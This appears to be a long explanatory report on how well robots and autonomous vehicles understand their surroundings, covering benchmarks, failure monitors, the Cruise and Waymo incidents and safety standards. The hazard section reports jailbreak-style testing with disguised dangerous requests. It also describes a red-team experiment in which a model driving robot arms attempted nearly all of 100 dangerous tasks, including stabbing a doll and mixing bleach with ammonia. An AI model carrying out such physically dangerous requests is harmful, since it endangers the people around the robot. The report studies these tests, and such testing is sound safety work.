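The 96% success rate could refer to single brackets or whole trays. If it refers to single brackets and errors are independent, the robot would fill a tray of 20 correctly only about 44% of the time. A 96% rate for whole trays would mean the robot is far more accurate. Google DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

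The trial is good evidence that a humanoid can do a repetitive job in a real factory after preparation. It is weaker evidence that one can handle unfamiliar situations, because the models had additional training. Infobae reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models improved greatly during a few weeks of this training. Parada acknowledged that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in specific scenarios and a wide range of tasks.

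The Chinese company X Square Robot tested its WALL-OSS-1.0 model on 312 tasks with real robots, without demonstrations or tuning for any of them. The model completed 55.1%, according to Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026). These tasks were different from those in the 96% result, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much tuning helps.

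A robot can also know about an object and still handle it poorly. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that with the previous version, Apollo succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Both tasks require much the same knowledge of light bulbs, but screwing one in also requires lining up the thread.

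### A language model in charge of a humanoid

General-purpose language models can now control robots without first being specialised for robotics. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), nine of them each controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models wrote and ran code to direct it, while a separate controller kept it balanced. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

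OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking around packages. It succeeded in 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six tasks, which included making a chess move, pouring water and putting a box on a shelf.

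Grasping caused much of the trouble. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at the dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model got the box onto the shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers.

A low score can also reflect how engineers connected the model to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by the testing firm Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using robot arms. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original control software. With new software that let it adjust speeds and send several commands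 at once, the same model succeeded in all ten and took about a quarter of the time.

A model's performance also depends on the input it receives. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), Astra picked the right object in 90% of attempts on a difficult test when it controlled a two-armed robot from camera images. It scored only 25% on an easier test when it had to choose among ready-made movements using a text description of the scene. The text may have left out position details needed for the movement, but Astra was also restricted to the ready-made movements.

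Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks. The earlier GPT-6 Astra did very well when a task needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled to insert tubes into a rack. The best specialised models were better at precise movements and worse at tasks that depended on meaning. Astra briefly had the highest average score, but another model could have come first if the benchmark had included a few more precision tasks.

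### Remembering what has happened

Many vision-language-action models use only the latest images, so they can lose track of which steps are finished. For example, a surgical robot can lose track when an instrument hides the clips.

Storing every picture would be slow, and most would be irrelevant. *MemER* (Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) trained a high-level network to select a few earlier images to keep. The network combines these with recent images to write the next instruction, which a second network turns into movement. This let a robot do tasks that required remembering several minutes of activity. Choosing what to keep is the hard part, because a detail may become important only later.

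The robot also has to detect when a step is complete. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3% accuracy at finding the right moment in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee flows at 30 millilitres a second, that error amounts to about 29 millilitres, which is harmless unless the mug has little room left.

Longer jobs remain very hard. Robots' Last Exam tests models on simulated workflows from cafés, shops, warehouses and laboratories. Its first results came out on 28 November 2026. According to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, none of nine models finished any of 16 workflows when controlling a simulated two-armed robot. With free-floating grippers instead of a robot body, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five. It also completed 46 of 80 separate tasks that began from a prepared state.

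Kiến Thức treats keeping track of the work over a long period as one of the main bottlenecks. That may be right, but accumulating errors could explain much of the result. If each step succeeds 46 times out of 80, even a robot with perfect memory would complete five independent steps in a row only about 6% of the time. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could give the robot an accurate written record of every finished step and measure how much its results improve.

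### Changing one thing at a time

Artificial Analysis changed the room, the lighting and the layout together, so its results don't show which change caused a failure. Two benchmarks from 2025 isolate the causes better. Both build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which leading vision-language-action models scored above 90%.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven things, including the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the arrangement of objects and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes to the camera or the starting pose could cut a model's success rate from 95% to below 30%. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaced objects, moved them, and changed the instructions and surroundings. Models that had scored over 90% fell to zero in its harder settings.

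| What changes | What the robot should do | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | Make the same movement in the room | It has tied movements to places in the picture |
| Arm's starting pose | Take a different path to the same object | It is partly replaying demonstrations |
| Target object replaced | Stop, or look for the target | The familiar scene triggers the movement |
| Same request in new words | The same task | It has learned particular phrases |
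| Request for a different task | The new task | It is not using the words, or can't do the new task |

The models coped well with new wording, but a robot that ignored instructions altogether would also pass that test. Fei and colleagues found that models often largely ignored their instructions. In LIBERO-PRO, models kept reaching for the usual place after an unrelated object had replaced the target, and their movements stayed the same when the instruction was gibberish.

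A robot that performs the old task after the instruction has changed may have processed the new request but lack the skill to carry it out. The gibberish test helps rule this out. If meaningless words produce the same movement as the original instruction, the words probably have little effect.

Training can easily lead a network to ignore the instruction. If every demonstration with a stove and a pot in view shows the pot going onto the stove, the network can work out the right movement from the picture alone and gains nothing by using the instruction. The jaw reading in the Seoul rabbit study offered a similar shortcut. One remedy is to record several tasks in the same scene, so that only the instructions distinguish them.

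Pretraining may still have given the network useful knowledge, but these failures show that further training on robot data didn't require the network to use it. The models were from 2025, but the specialised models' trouble with meaning on RoboDojo suggests that the problem remained in autumn 2026.

### Driving models that give reasons

If a model wrote down its reasons before acting, engineers might be able to check whether it was using the right information. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a driving model that writes a short explanation, such as that it should slow down for a cyclist ahead, and then generates a path. Nvidia trained it on examples that link each driving decision to its visible causes. On difficult cases, it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only a path. It took 99 milliseconds to respond, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels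 about two metres.

A driving model's explanation could be correct without having caused the car's action. The image of a cyclist might separately produce the sentence about slowing down and the slower path. Nvidia used reinforcement learning to make the text and the path agree more often, and its measure of consistency rose by 37%. This makes the text more useful for predicting what the car will do. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning in the text causes the action, since a model can also become more consistent by learning to write explanations that fit paths it would have chosen anyway.

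To test whether a model's reasoning causes the path it plans, researchers have to alter the reasoning and see whether the path changes. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song and colleagues trained several driving models on explanations matched to plans. Removing the explanations made little difference to the quality of the plans, but removing information about the car's motion and route made the plans much worse. They concluded that the reasoning was mostly a by-product.

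Those models did not include Alpamayo, which gets better results with reasoning. Its results suggest that the text, or at least training on it, helps. A more direct test would keep the camera images the same and replace "a cyclist is ahead" with "the lane is clear" in the model's reasoning. If the car still slowed down, the sentence would not be controlling the path. That might even be safer, because a false sentence could then do less damage.

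### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

Broad knowledge should be particularly useful for hazards that are missing from robot training data. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, introduced by Sermanet and colleagues in March 2025, tests this by having models judge which actions would be undesirable, using questions based partly on hospital injury reports and pictures of real scenes. With written safety rules, the best result matched the benchmark's expected judgements 84.3% of the time.

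The newer ASIMOV-Jailbreak contains disguised dangerous requests. Infobae and IT之家 both report that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that oversees the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier model. UA.News gives 98.8% and 73.5%, and puts the number of prompts at 1,500. Both sets of figures show a large improvement, but roughly eight to 18 of the prompts would still have worked.

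Other models have attempted tasks that were openly dangerous. Robocurve connected three models to a pair of real robot arms and asked them to perform tasks such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster or mixing bleach with ammonia. GPT-6 Astra attempted 97 of 100 dangerous tasks and never refused, according to *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20 times, always when asked to stab a baby doll. Robocurve's co-founder Jay Chooi noted that such models consistently refuse harmful requests in a chat.

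A model may judge a danger correctly in conversation without that judgement affecting its movements. Leong adds that many attempts failed only because the arms were clumsy or overheated, so better motor skills would make these models more dangerous.

A robot can also have the right information but lack the skill to act on it. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once, including GPT-6.2 Astra. The experiment doesn't show whether those seven planned to be gentle and failed, or never adjusted their grip.

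Gemini Robotics 2.5 has a safeguard that steers the robot away from physical hazards as it moves. IT之家 reports that the safeguard raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. Those figures are more relevant to judging what a robot will do in a kitchen than its answers to questions about injuries.

### Whether scale will close the gap

People who expect general models to take over can point to how fast the models are improving. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, scored 46.1 out of 100 on Artificial Analysis's humanoid test, which gives partial credit. Less than three months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0. Claude Fable's score rose from 29.1 to 57.5 between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model could "totally" come to provide both the reasoning and the movements.

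Robots have also learned more from pictures alone than sceptics expected. Robots with no sense of force learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter from video demonstrations. A roboticist who had set a series of household challenges said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had expected both tasks to require a sense of force.

The opposing view is that a robot can describe a hazard very well and still act too late. GPT-6 Astra paused for seconds at a time between movements. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 6 metres in a two-second pause. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board a robot. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) says that the most impressive demonstrations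 last only minutes and predicts that the remaining problems will take many years or even decades to solve.

The recent scores cast doubt on a forecast of decades, at least for tasks that allow time to think. They are weaker evidence about how models handle sudden hazards, because most of the humanoid tasks let the model stop and plan its next move. *Robot-Use Agents*, a personal essay hosted on MIT's website, treats delay and unreliability as real obstacles, especially for safety-critical use, but its author suspects they can be overcome.

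Developers can partly avoid the delay by pairing a large, slow model with a small, fast one on the robot. The large model might infer from toys on a kitchen floor that a toddler lives there, and instruct the small one to move the arm slowly and keep hot pans away from the edge. This applies the large model's broad knowledge early, while there is time to use it. But if the toddler then reaches for a pan, the small model has to detect the hand and stop the arm. Testing the large model's knowledge would therefore provide little evidence of whether the robot will stop in time.

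## Recognising the limits of its own understanding, and what to do then

A robot in that kitchen will eventually meet something that neither of its models can handle. It then needs a way to tell that its picture of the situation has become unreliable, and a safe way to respond. The second need is easy to underestimate. In 2023 a driverless car in San Francisco correctly detected that it had been in a collision, but its programmed response was to pull over, and it did so with a pedestrian underneath it.

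### Why a network's confidence is a poor alarm

The obvious sign to use is the network's own confidence. A network that classifies objects gives each category a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

p = exp(z) / (sum of exp(z) over all categories)

Suppose the categories are vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle, and an object gets scores of 6, 1 and 1. The probability of "vehicle" is 98.7%. But the three probabilities must add up to 100%, so if the object is a fallen tree, the network can only divide that 100% among three wrong answers. An unfamiliar object can also produce unusually large scores. If all three scores double, the probability of "vehicle" rises to 99.99%, although the network has no better evidence than before.

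Engineers can adjust a machine's probabilities so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. They do this with recorded data, so the adjustment holds only in similar conditions, but an alarm is needed mainly when conditions are different.

A policy that controls a robot can also be wrong while showing no sign of uncertainty. After dropping a needle, it may continue the same smooth movement it would have used to deliver the needle. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on what a surgical robot's camera normally shows. Using the spread among the model's forecasts, a measure of its uncertainty, as the alarm detected only 4.1% of failures, compared with 95.6% when they used the same model to score what had actually happened.

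### Three kinds of monitor

One way to build a runtime monitor is to train several networks from different random starting values and raise an alarm when they disagree. They tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. However, they learn from the same data, so they may all make the same mistake.

A monitor can instead learn what normal camera images look like and score how unusual each new one is. This works well for blood on the lens, but badly when each image looks normal and the sequence is wrong, such as when a needle slips slowly out of the gripper. The monitor may also raise an alarm over something new but harmless.

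Huang and colleagues developed FoMo-FD, which checks whether events match what the robot's action should have caused. They compared it with monitors of the other two kinds on the same recordings. The two monitors that score images used a camera on the robot's wrist.

| Failure | Runs | Detected by disagreement among three policies | Detected by unfamiliar images | Detected by FoMo-FD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
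| Dropped needle | 20 | 19 | 12 | 20 |
| Blood over the camera's view | 40 | 3 | 40 | 40 |
| Sideways drift while handling a ring | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Frozen camera image | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Misaligned insertion | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| All 20 kinds of failure | 320 | 103 | 198 | 306 |

Each of the three monitors raised two false alarms in 80 successful runs, so the better detection did not come from a more sensitive setting.

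The frozen camera shows why the robot's commands matter. Each repeated image looks ordinary, and three policies looking at the same ordinary image have no reason to disagree. But the arm should be moving, and the image isn't changing. When the team withheld the commands from FoMo-FD, it detected only two of the ten frozen cameras. (A simple check for repeated images would do this job too, as Huang and colleagues point out.)

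The team also tried a small general vision-language model, given descriptions of the task and its possible failures. Using the wrist camera, it detected 17.8% of failures and raised false alarms in 16.2% of successful runs. Larger models might do considerably better.

### How FoMo-FD sets its alarm

FoMo-FD learns only from successes. Given four successive images and the next four commands, it learns to turn random noise into a compressed description of the image that should follow. The robot model π0 turns noise into movements in much the same way.

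FoMo-FD checks a real image by running the process backwards. An image that fits the commands leads back to ordinary noise, with values mostly near zero, while one that doesn't fit leads to larger values. The score is the sum of the squared values, so it grows quickly as events depart from what the model learned.

The team then has to decide how high a score should raise the alarm. For each task, they run the policy until they have N successes, note the highest score in each run, and sort these peaks from lowest to highest. The threshold is the peak with rank

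⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm in a successful run, and the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 19 and α = 0.05, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest score from the 19 runs.

If a twentieth successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest peak. The chance that the new run has it, and so sets off the alarm, is therefore at most 1 in 20. The team doesn't need to assume anything about what failures look like.

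But the 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the team might have collected. A set could contain only low peaks by chance, and for about one set in seven the true false-alarm rate would exceed 10%. A stricter limit also takes more data, with at least 99 successes needed for α = 0.01. The limit covers only false alarms, so the team has to measure the detection rate in tests.

Huang and colleagues ran those tests on four tasks. Picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post were done in simulation. Pulling back tissue and inserting a small tube called a shunt were done with a real da Vinci research robot and synthetic tissue. Across the 20 kinds of failure, FoMo-FD had a detection rate of 95.6% and a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. Because there were only 80 successful runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 8.7%.

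The delay after a failure began averaged 0.98 seconds. It ranged from 0.07 seconds, when the gripper lost hold of tissue, to 3.4 seconds, when a needle started in an unusual place.

The headline figure is less impressive because the team deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures. FoMo-FD detected 98.7% of those but only 87.8% of the 90 that happened on their own. With a fixed camera instead of the wrist camera, it detected only 46.2% of all failures. Surgical robots in hospitals normally rely on an endoscope, so the wrist-camera result may not carry over to them.

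#### A new patient

The 5% limit holds only if the new run is interchangeable with the earlier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 19 peaks range from 80 to 100 and that a patient's fattier tissue adds 15 to every score. Any run that would have peaked above 85 sets off the alarm, even though the robot is working correctly. If the tissue lowered the scores instead, false alarms would stay rare but the monitor would miss more failures.

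Setting the threshold with one run on each of 19 patients, rather than 19 runs on one patient, would help because the twentieth patient could then be a fair draw from the same group. Even then, a threshold set at one hospital may work poorly at another with different equipment. The Seoul team's phase predictor, for example, became useless with an unfamiliar endoscope.

#### False alarms over a whole operation

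A low false-alarm rate for one task can be a high rate for an operation. The surgical robot SRT-H carried out 17 tasks in a row. If each successful task has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.025)^17 ≈ 35%

To keep that figure at 5%, the limit for each task would have to be about 0.3%, which would require about 330 successful runs of each task. In practice the alarms would probably cluster. Unusual tissue might set off several in one patient, while most patients had none.

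Even with a good monitor, most alarms could be false. For example, if one task in 100 fails, 1,000 tasks could produce about 10 true alarms and 25 false ones. The robot's response to an alarm therefore has to be tolerable when nothing is wrong.

### What a machine can do after an alarm

FoMo-FD only raises an alarm, and its designers leave recovery to future work. Which fallback is suitable depends largely on what happens if the machine does nothing.

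| Machine | Possible fallback | What happens while it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Orbiting spacecraft | Safe mode | It stays in orbit while controllers investigate |
| Car | Stop in its lane or pull over | It blocks traffic, and another vehicle may hit it |
| Lander during descent | Switch to another sensor or estimate | It falls or uses up fuel |
| Surgical robot | Hold still or withdraw | The patient keeps breathing and may keep bleeding |

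An orbiting craft needs no engine to stay up, so it can wait in safe mode for days or weeks. A lander can't wait, because if its engine stopped for five seconds above the Moon, it would gain about 8 metres per second of downward speed, and hovering would use fuel it needs for the landing. Its fallback has to keep it flying, and a bad choice can cause a crash, as happened when Hakuto-R's software rejected correct altimeter data.

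Surgery is difficult because the safest response changes from moment to moment. Suppose an alarm sounds while a robot is working beside a damaged blood vessel. If its gripper is pinching the vessel shut, the robot should hold still, because letting go would restart the bleeding. If the gripper is empty, holding still wastes time and may block the surgeon's way in.

To choose well, the robot has to know what it is holding and how far the operation has got, but the alarm may mean that it is wrong about these things. A cruder rule might be safer, such as switching off any cutting current, keeping hold of whatever is in the gripper and calling the surgeon.

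### The Cruise crash

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, gave its cars several fallbacks. Depending on the fault, a car could finish its trip, pull over, slow gradually to a stop, or stop quickly in its lane. After a collision, the software based its response partly on what the car had hit and which side of the car was struck.

This choice went badly wrong on the night of 2 October 2023. The main source is an analysis that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent and released with parts blacked out. An empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman who had stepped onto the far crosswalk against her signal crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which began braking a quarter of a second before it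 hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after contact. It set off again a twentieth of a second later and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. It finally stopped 8.8 seconds after first hitting her.

Exponent found no broken sensor or other hardware failure, and no software fault that could have contributed. The software registered the collision and used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to work out where the impact was. By then the woman was so close that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision with a person, but its response to a side collision was to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the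 software kept looking for a place to stop.

Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, because other traffic may hit a car that stays in its lane. But the software should have required good evidence that nobody was under the car before moving, because moving could kill a person there and an unnecessary stop usually just blocks some traffic. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

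A monitor that had no information about pedestrians stopped the car when it detected that the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the other wheels. This check is similar to FoMo-FD's check that an action has its expected effect, but much simpler. Without the monitor, the car might have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

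Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but would not have driven on afterwards. Koopman is more critical of the car's driving before the impact. Almost five seconds earlier, its software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the car's own way. The car kept accelerating, and later lost track of the woman just after the Nissan had struck her a few feet away. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. No human driver reacts that fast, but quick reactions are supposed to be an advantage of driverless cars.

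Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for a remote worker's approval before moving again. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already pulling over. The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

Cruise briefed regulators the next day without pointing out that its car had dragged the woman. It relied on a video to show this, but connection problems disrupted the video in several meetings. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October.

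### The San Francisco power cut

Waiting for a person's approval can also fail, as Waymo found in the same city two years later. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a remote assistant's confirmation that they should proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

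According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, its cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests rose far above their usual level and replies slowed, so some cars sat at dark intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other drivers to swerve around them.

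Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo says that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's transport planning authority. SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops rather than cars. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

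Remote help works on an ordinary day because few cars need it at once. If each of the 829 cars needed help 1% of the time, about eight would need it at a typical moment. In a power cut, hundreds of cars with the same software meet the same problem at the same time. Suppose the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrive. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer. These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote staff it has for each car.

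Stalled cars can make the queue worse by trapping others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear the jam, somebody may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff deal with each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This is sensible because a single light that appears dark might be a camera problem, but a power cut is much more likely when every light in the district appears dark.

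The change won't help much when the cars share a different problem. In November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco and Waymo cars again blocked intersections, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). One stood in a flooded crosswalk while traffic drove around it. Stopping there was better than driving into deep water, as a Waymo car had done in April, but the company still had to pause its service in the city.

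### How quickly people can take over

Braking is the best-measured human response. Exponent's analysis for Cruise cites studies in which attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to a hazard they expected, and 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. A car at 45 mph travels 40 to 60 metres in 2 to 3 seconds.

Those drivers were already controlling their cars. A person taking over from a machine may first have to look up and work out what is happening, so a takeover probably takes at least this long. The Uber operator in Tempe, who had been watching a television show, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

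Remote workers start with even less information. Cruise's staff needed up to five seconds to connect and would have needed more time to judge whether the car could safely move. A quick answer can also be wrong, as when a Waymo assistant failed to recognise an active school bus in Austin.

It takes much longer when somebody outside the company notices the problem. Futurism reports that calls from San Francisco's traffic dispatchers to Waymo about stalled cars have lasted about 20 minutes on average. SFCTA reports that city officials once waited almost an hour for a response during the power cut.

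A surgeon standing beside the patient can step in far sooner, but not immediately. FoMo-FD takes about a second to raise its alarm. If the surgeon then reacts as fast as an attentive driver, 2.1 to 2.6 seconds pass between the start of the failure and the surgeon's first movement. In that time, an instrument moving at 50 millimetres a second, the speed limit of the Seoul rabbit robot, could travel more than 10 centimetres. The robot therefore has to respond first, even if only by holding still and switching off the current.

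## Arguing that such a system is safe, and who must be convinced

Before a machine goes into use, its developers have to persuade somebody that it will behave safely, including when it meets something it can't handle. Engineers usually do this by tracing each safety requirement to a component and testing that component. This works well for brakes but much less well for a requirement like "recognise a closed lane", because nobody can list everything that counts as a closed lane.

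### Requirements that nobody can finish writing

Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, engineers first identify hazards and rate each one by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily someone could still prevent it. The rating determines how rigorous the design and testing must be. For brake failure, a team can specify the pressure the brakes must reach within a certain time of a command, assign that requirement to a controller and a valve, and test both.

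A team that tries the same with closed lanes might begin with "a lane is closed if a line of cones crosses it". But road crews also use barrels, flares and parked trucks, and a single cone may have fallen off a truck. Police can also close a freeway by driving slowly across it. The team can add each of these cases, but it cannot know when the list is complete.

According to *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024), a central difficulty with autonomous systems is that designers can define the systems' objectives only partly or implicitly. A person asked to drive from York to London decides the details on the way, but a self-driving car has to make those decisions without a person's understanding of the context. Driverless trains have a good safety record partly because fences and signals remove most such decisions.

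With machine learning, developers can supply examples of closed lanes instead of defining them. No separate part of the trained network corresponds to the requirement, because millions of adjustable numbers contribute to every output. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety engineers on a conference panel wanted to keep tracing requirements but extend the practice to cover dependence on data. For example, a team could link "closures at night" to a set of night recordings and the network's results on them. Those links would show which examples the team used, but not what the network learned from them.

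Engineers can still specify some of the requirement exactly. Suppose a car travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second) must stop before the cones, with one second to react and gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared. It travels 29 metres while reacting and 140 metres while braking, so it must recognise the closure from about 170 metres away. To place a cone to within half a metre at that distance, it must measure the cone's direction to within about 0.17 degrees. Engineers can trace both figures to the camera's resolution and mounting, but the word "closure" remains undefined.

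### Working as designed and still unsafe

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes ISO 26262 as fault-oriented, meaning that it deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as when a camera cable breaks and the car fails to detect traffic cones. A hazard can also arise when every part works as designed, for example if the software treats the cones as separate obstacles and steers between them. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of hazard, which *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as coming from "correct but inadequate function".

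A broken part and an inadequate design need different remedies. A spare camera protects against a broken one, but it doesn't help if both cameras send much the same picture to the same inadequate network. The A320 at Warsaw had a design problem too. Its sensors and computers worked as specified, but its rules for detecting a landing didn't suit that landing.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The entries below are invented examples.

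| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Cones in a standard layout, which the car avoids in tests | Cones behind a truck, which the car detects too late in tests |
| Unknown | An odd layout nobody has considered, which the car would handle | An odd layout nobody has considered, which the car would drive into |

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, explain that developers use verification to address known hazardous scenarios and validation to look for unknown ones. In both, developers try to identify the triggering condition, the set of circumstances that exposes a weakness. They can then improve the software or keep the car away from those circumstances.

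Triggering conditions are hard to find because they often involve combinations. For example, an obstacle may be dangerous only when other obstacles stand in particular places. With ten features of a scene and five possible values for each, there are almost 10 million combinations. Hodge and colleagues had one language model write scenarios and a second one criticise them. They ran the scenarios in a simulator and generated more like those that exposed weaknesses. This can uncover cases that engineers wouldn't have listed, but only those that the language model can come up with and the simulator can reproduce, and nobody can tell how many hazardous scenarios remain undiscovered.

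Two further standards build on these. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI in road vehicles. According to Hodge and colleagues, it sets out what developers must achieve but not how to measure or verify it. UL 4600 covers autonomous products as a whole and centres on the safety case. It lists many topics the case must address, but doesn't prescribe a design or set a pass mark for driving.

### A safety case for one claim

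The University of York has published SACE, a method for building safety cases. In the 2026 version, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), the top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operating life. Developers argue this separately for conditions inside and outside the system's intended operating context. For those inside, they identify hazardous scenarios, describe how the system will operate safely in them, and show that the design achieves this. They must also justify confidence in these steps, for example by explaining why the list of hazardous scenarios is complete enough.

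The method can be applied to the claim "the car will not enter a closed lane". This claim is too strict, because an officer may wave traffic into a coned-off lane, or the car may have to swerve into one to avoid a worse crash. Li and colleagues report support for a published hierarchy of rules that makes such trade-offs explicit. A better claim is that, on the freeways where it is meant to operate, the car will enter a closed lane only in those two cases, with errors rarer than an agreed limit. SACE doesn't supply that limit, and Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists.

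| Step | Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The listed types of closure cover those the car will meet | Road agencies' rules, fleet recordings, advice from road crews | Crews improvise, and police can close a road without cones |
| Understanding | The car recognises a closure from at least 170 metres | Tests on recorded and staged closures, by day and night | The test layouts may be too similar to the training data |
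| Decision | With a correct picture of the road, the car stays out | Simulations that combine closures with other hazards | Some combinations are untested |
| Action | The car follows its planned path | Brake and steering tests under ISO 26262 | Little, since these are conventional parts |
| Outside the context | The car detects that it can't interpret the road and responds safely | Trials with unfamiliar scenes, drills with remote staff | It may be wrong without any sign of uncertainty, and stopping has risks of its own |

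ISO/PAS 8800 applies mainly to the evidence that the system understands its situation, such as whether the training data includes enough closures at night. An assessor could use the topics in UL 4600 to look for missing rows, such as camera maintenance.

A developer can't avoid the last row by declaring closed lanes outside the operating context, because the car would still have to recognise a closure to stay out of it.

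The York researchers also analyse the car's understanding and its decisions separately, looking first for errors in its picture of the world and then for decisions that would be bad even if that picture were perfect. In its June 2026 recall, Waymo named a possible fault of each kind, and its remedy addressed both. When cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, the top claim was clearly false, but outsiders couldn't tell which sub-claim had failed.

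#### Recording the doubts

Another approach, Assurance 2.0, makes doubts a formal part of the case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies it to self-driving cars. Developers record "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and must answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. One defeater for the understanding row might be that wind has knocked over half the cones.

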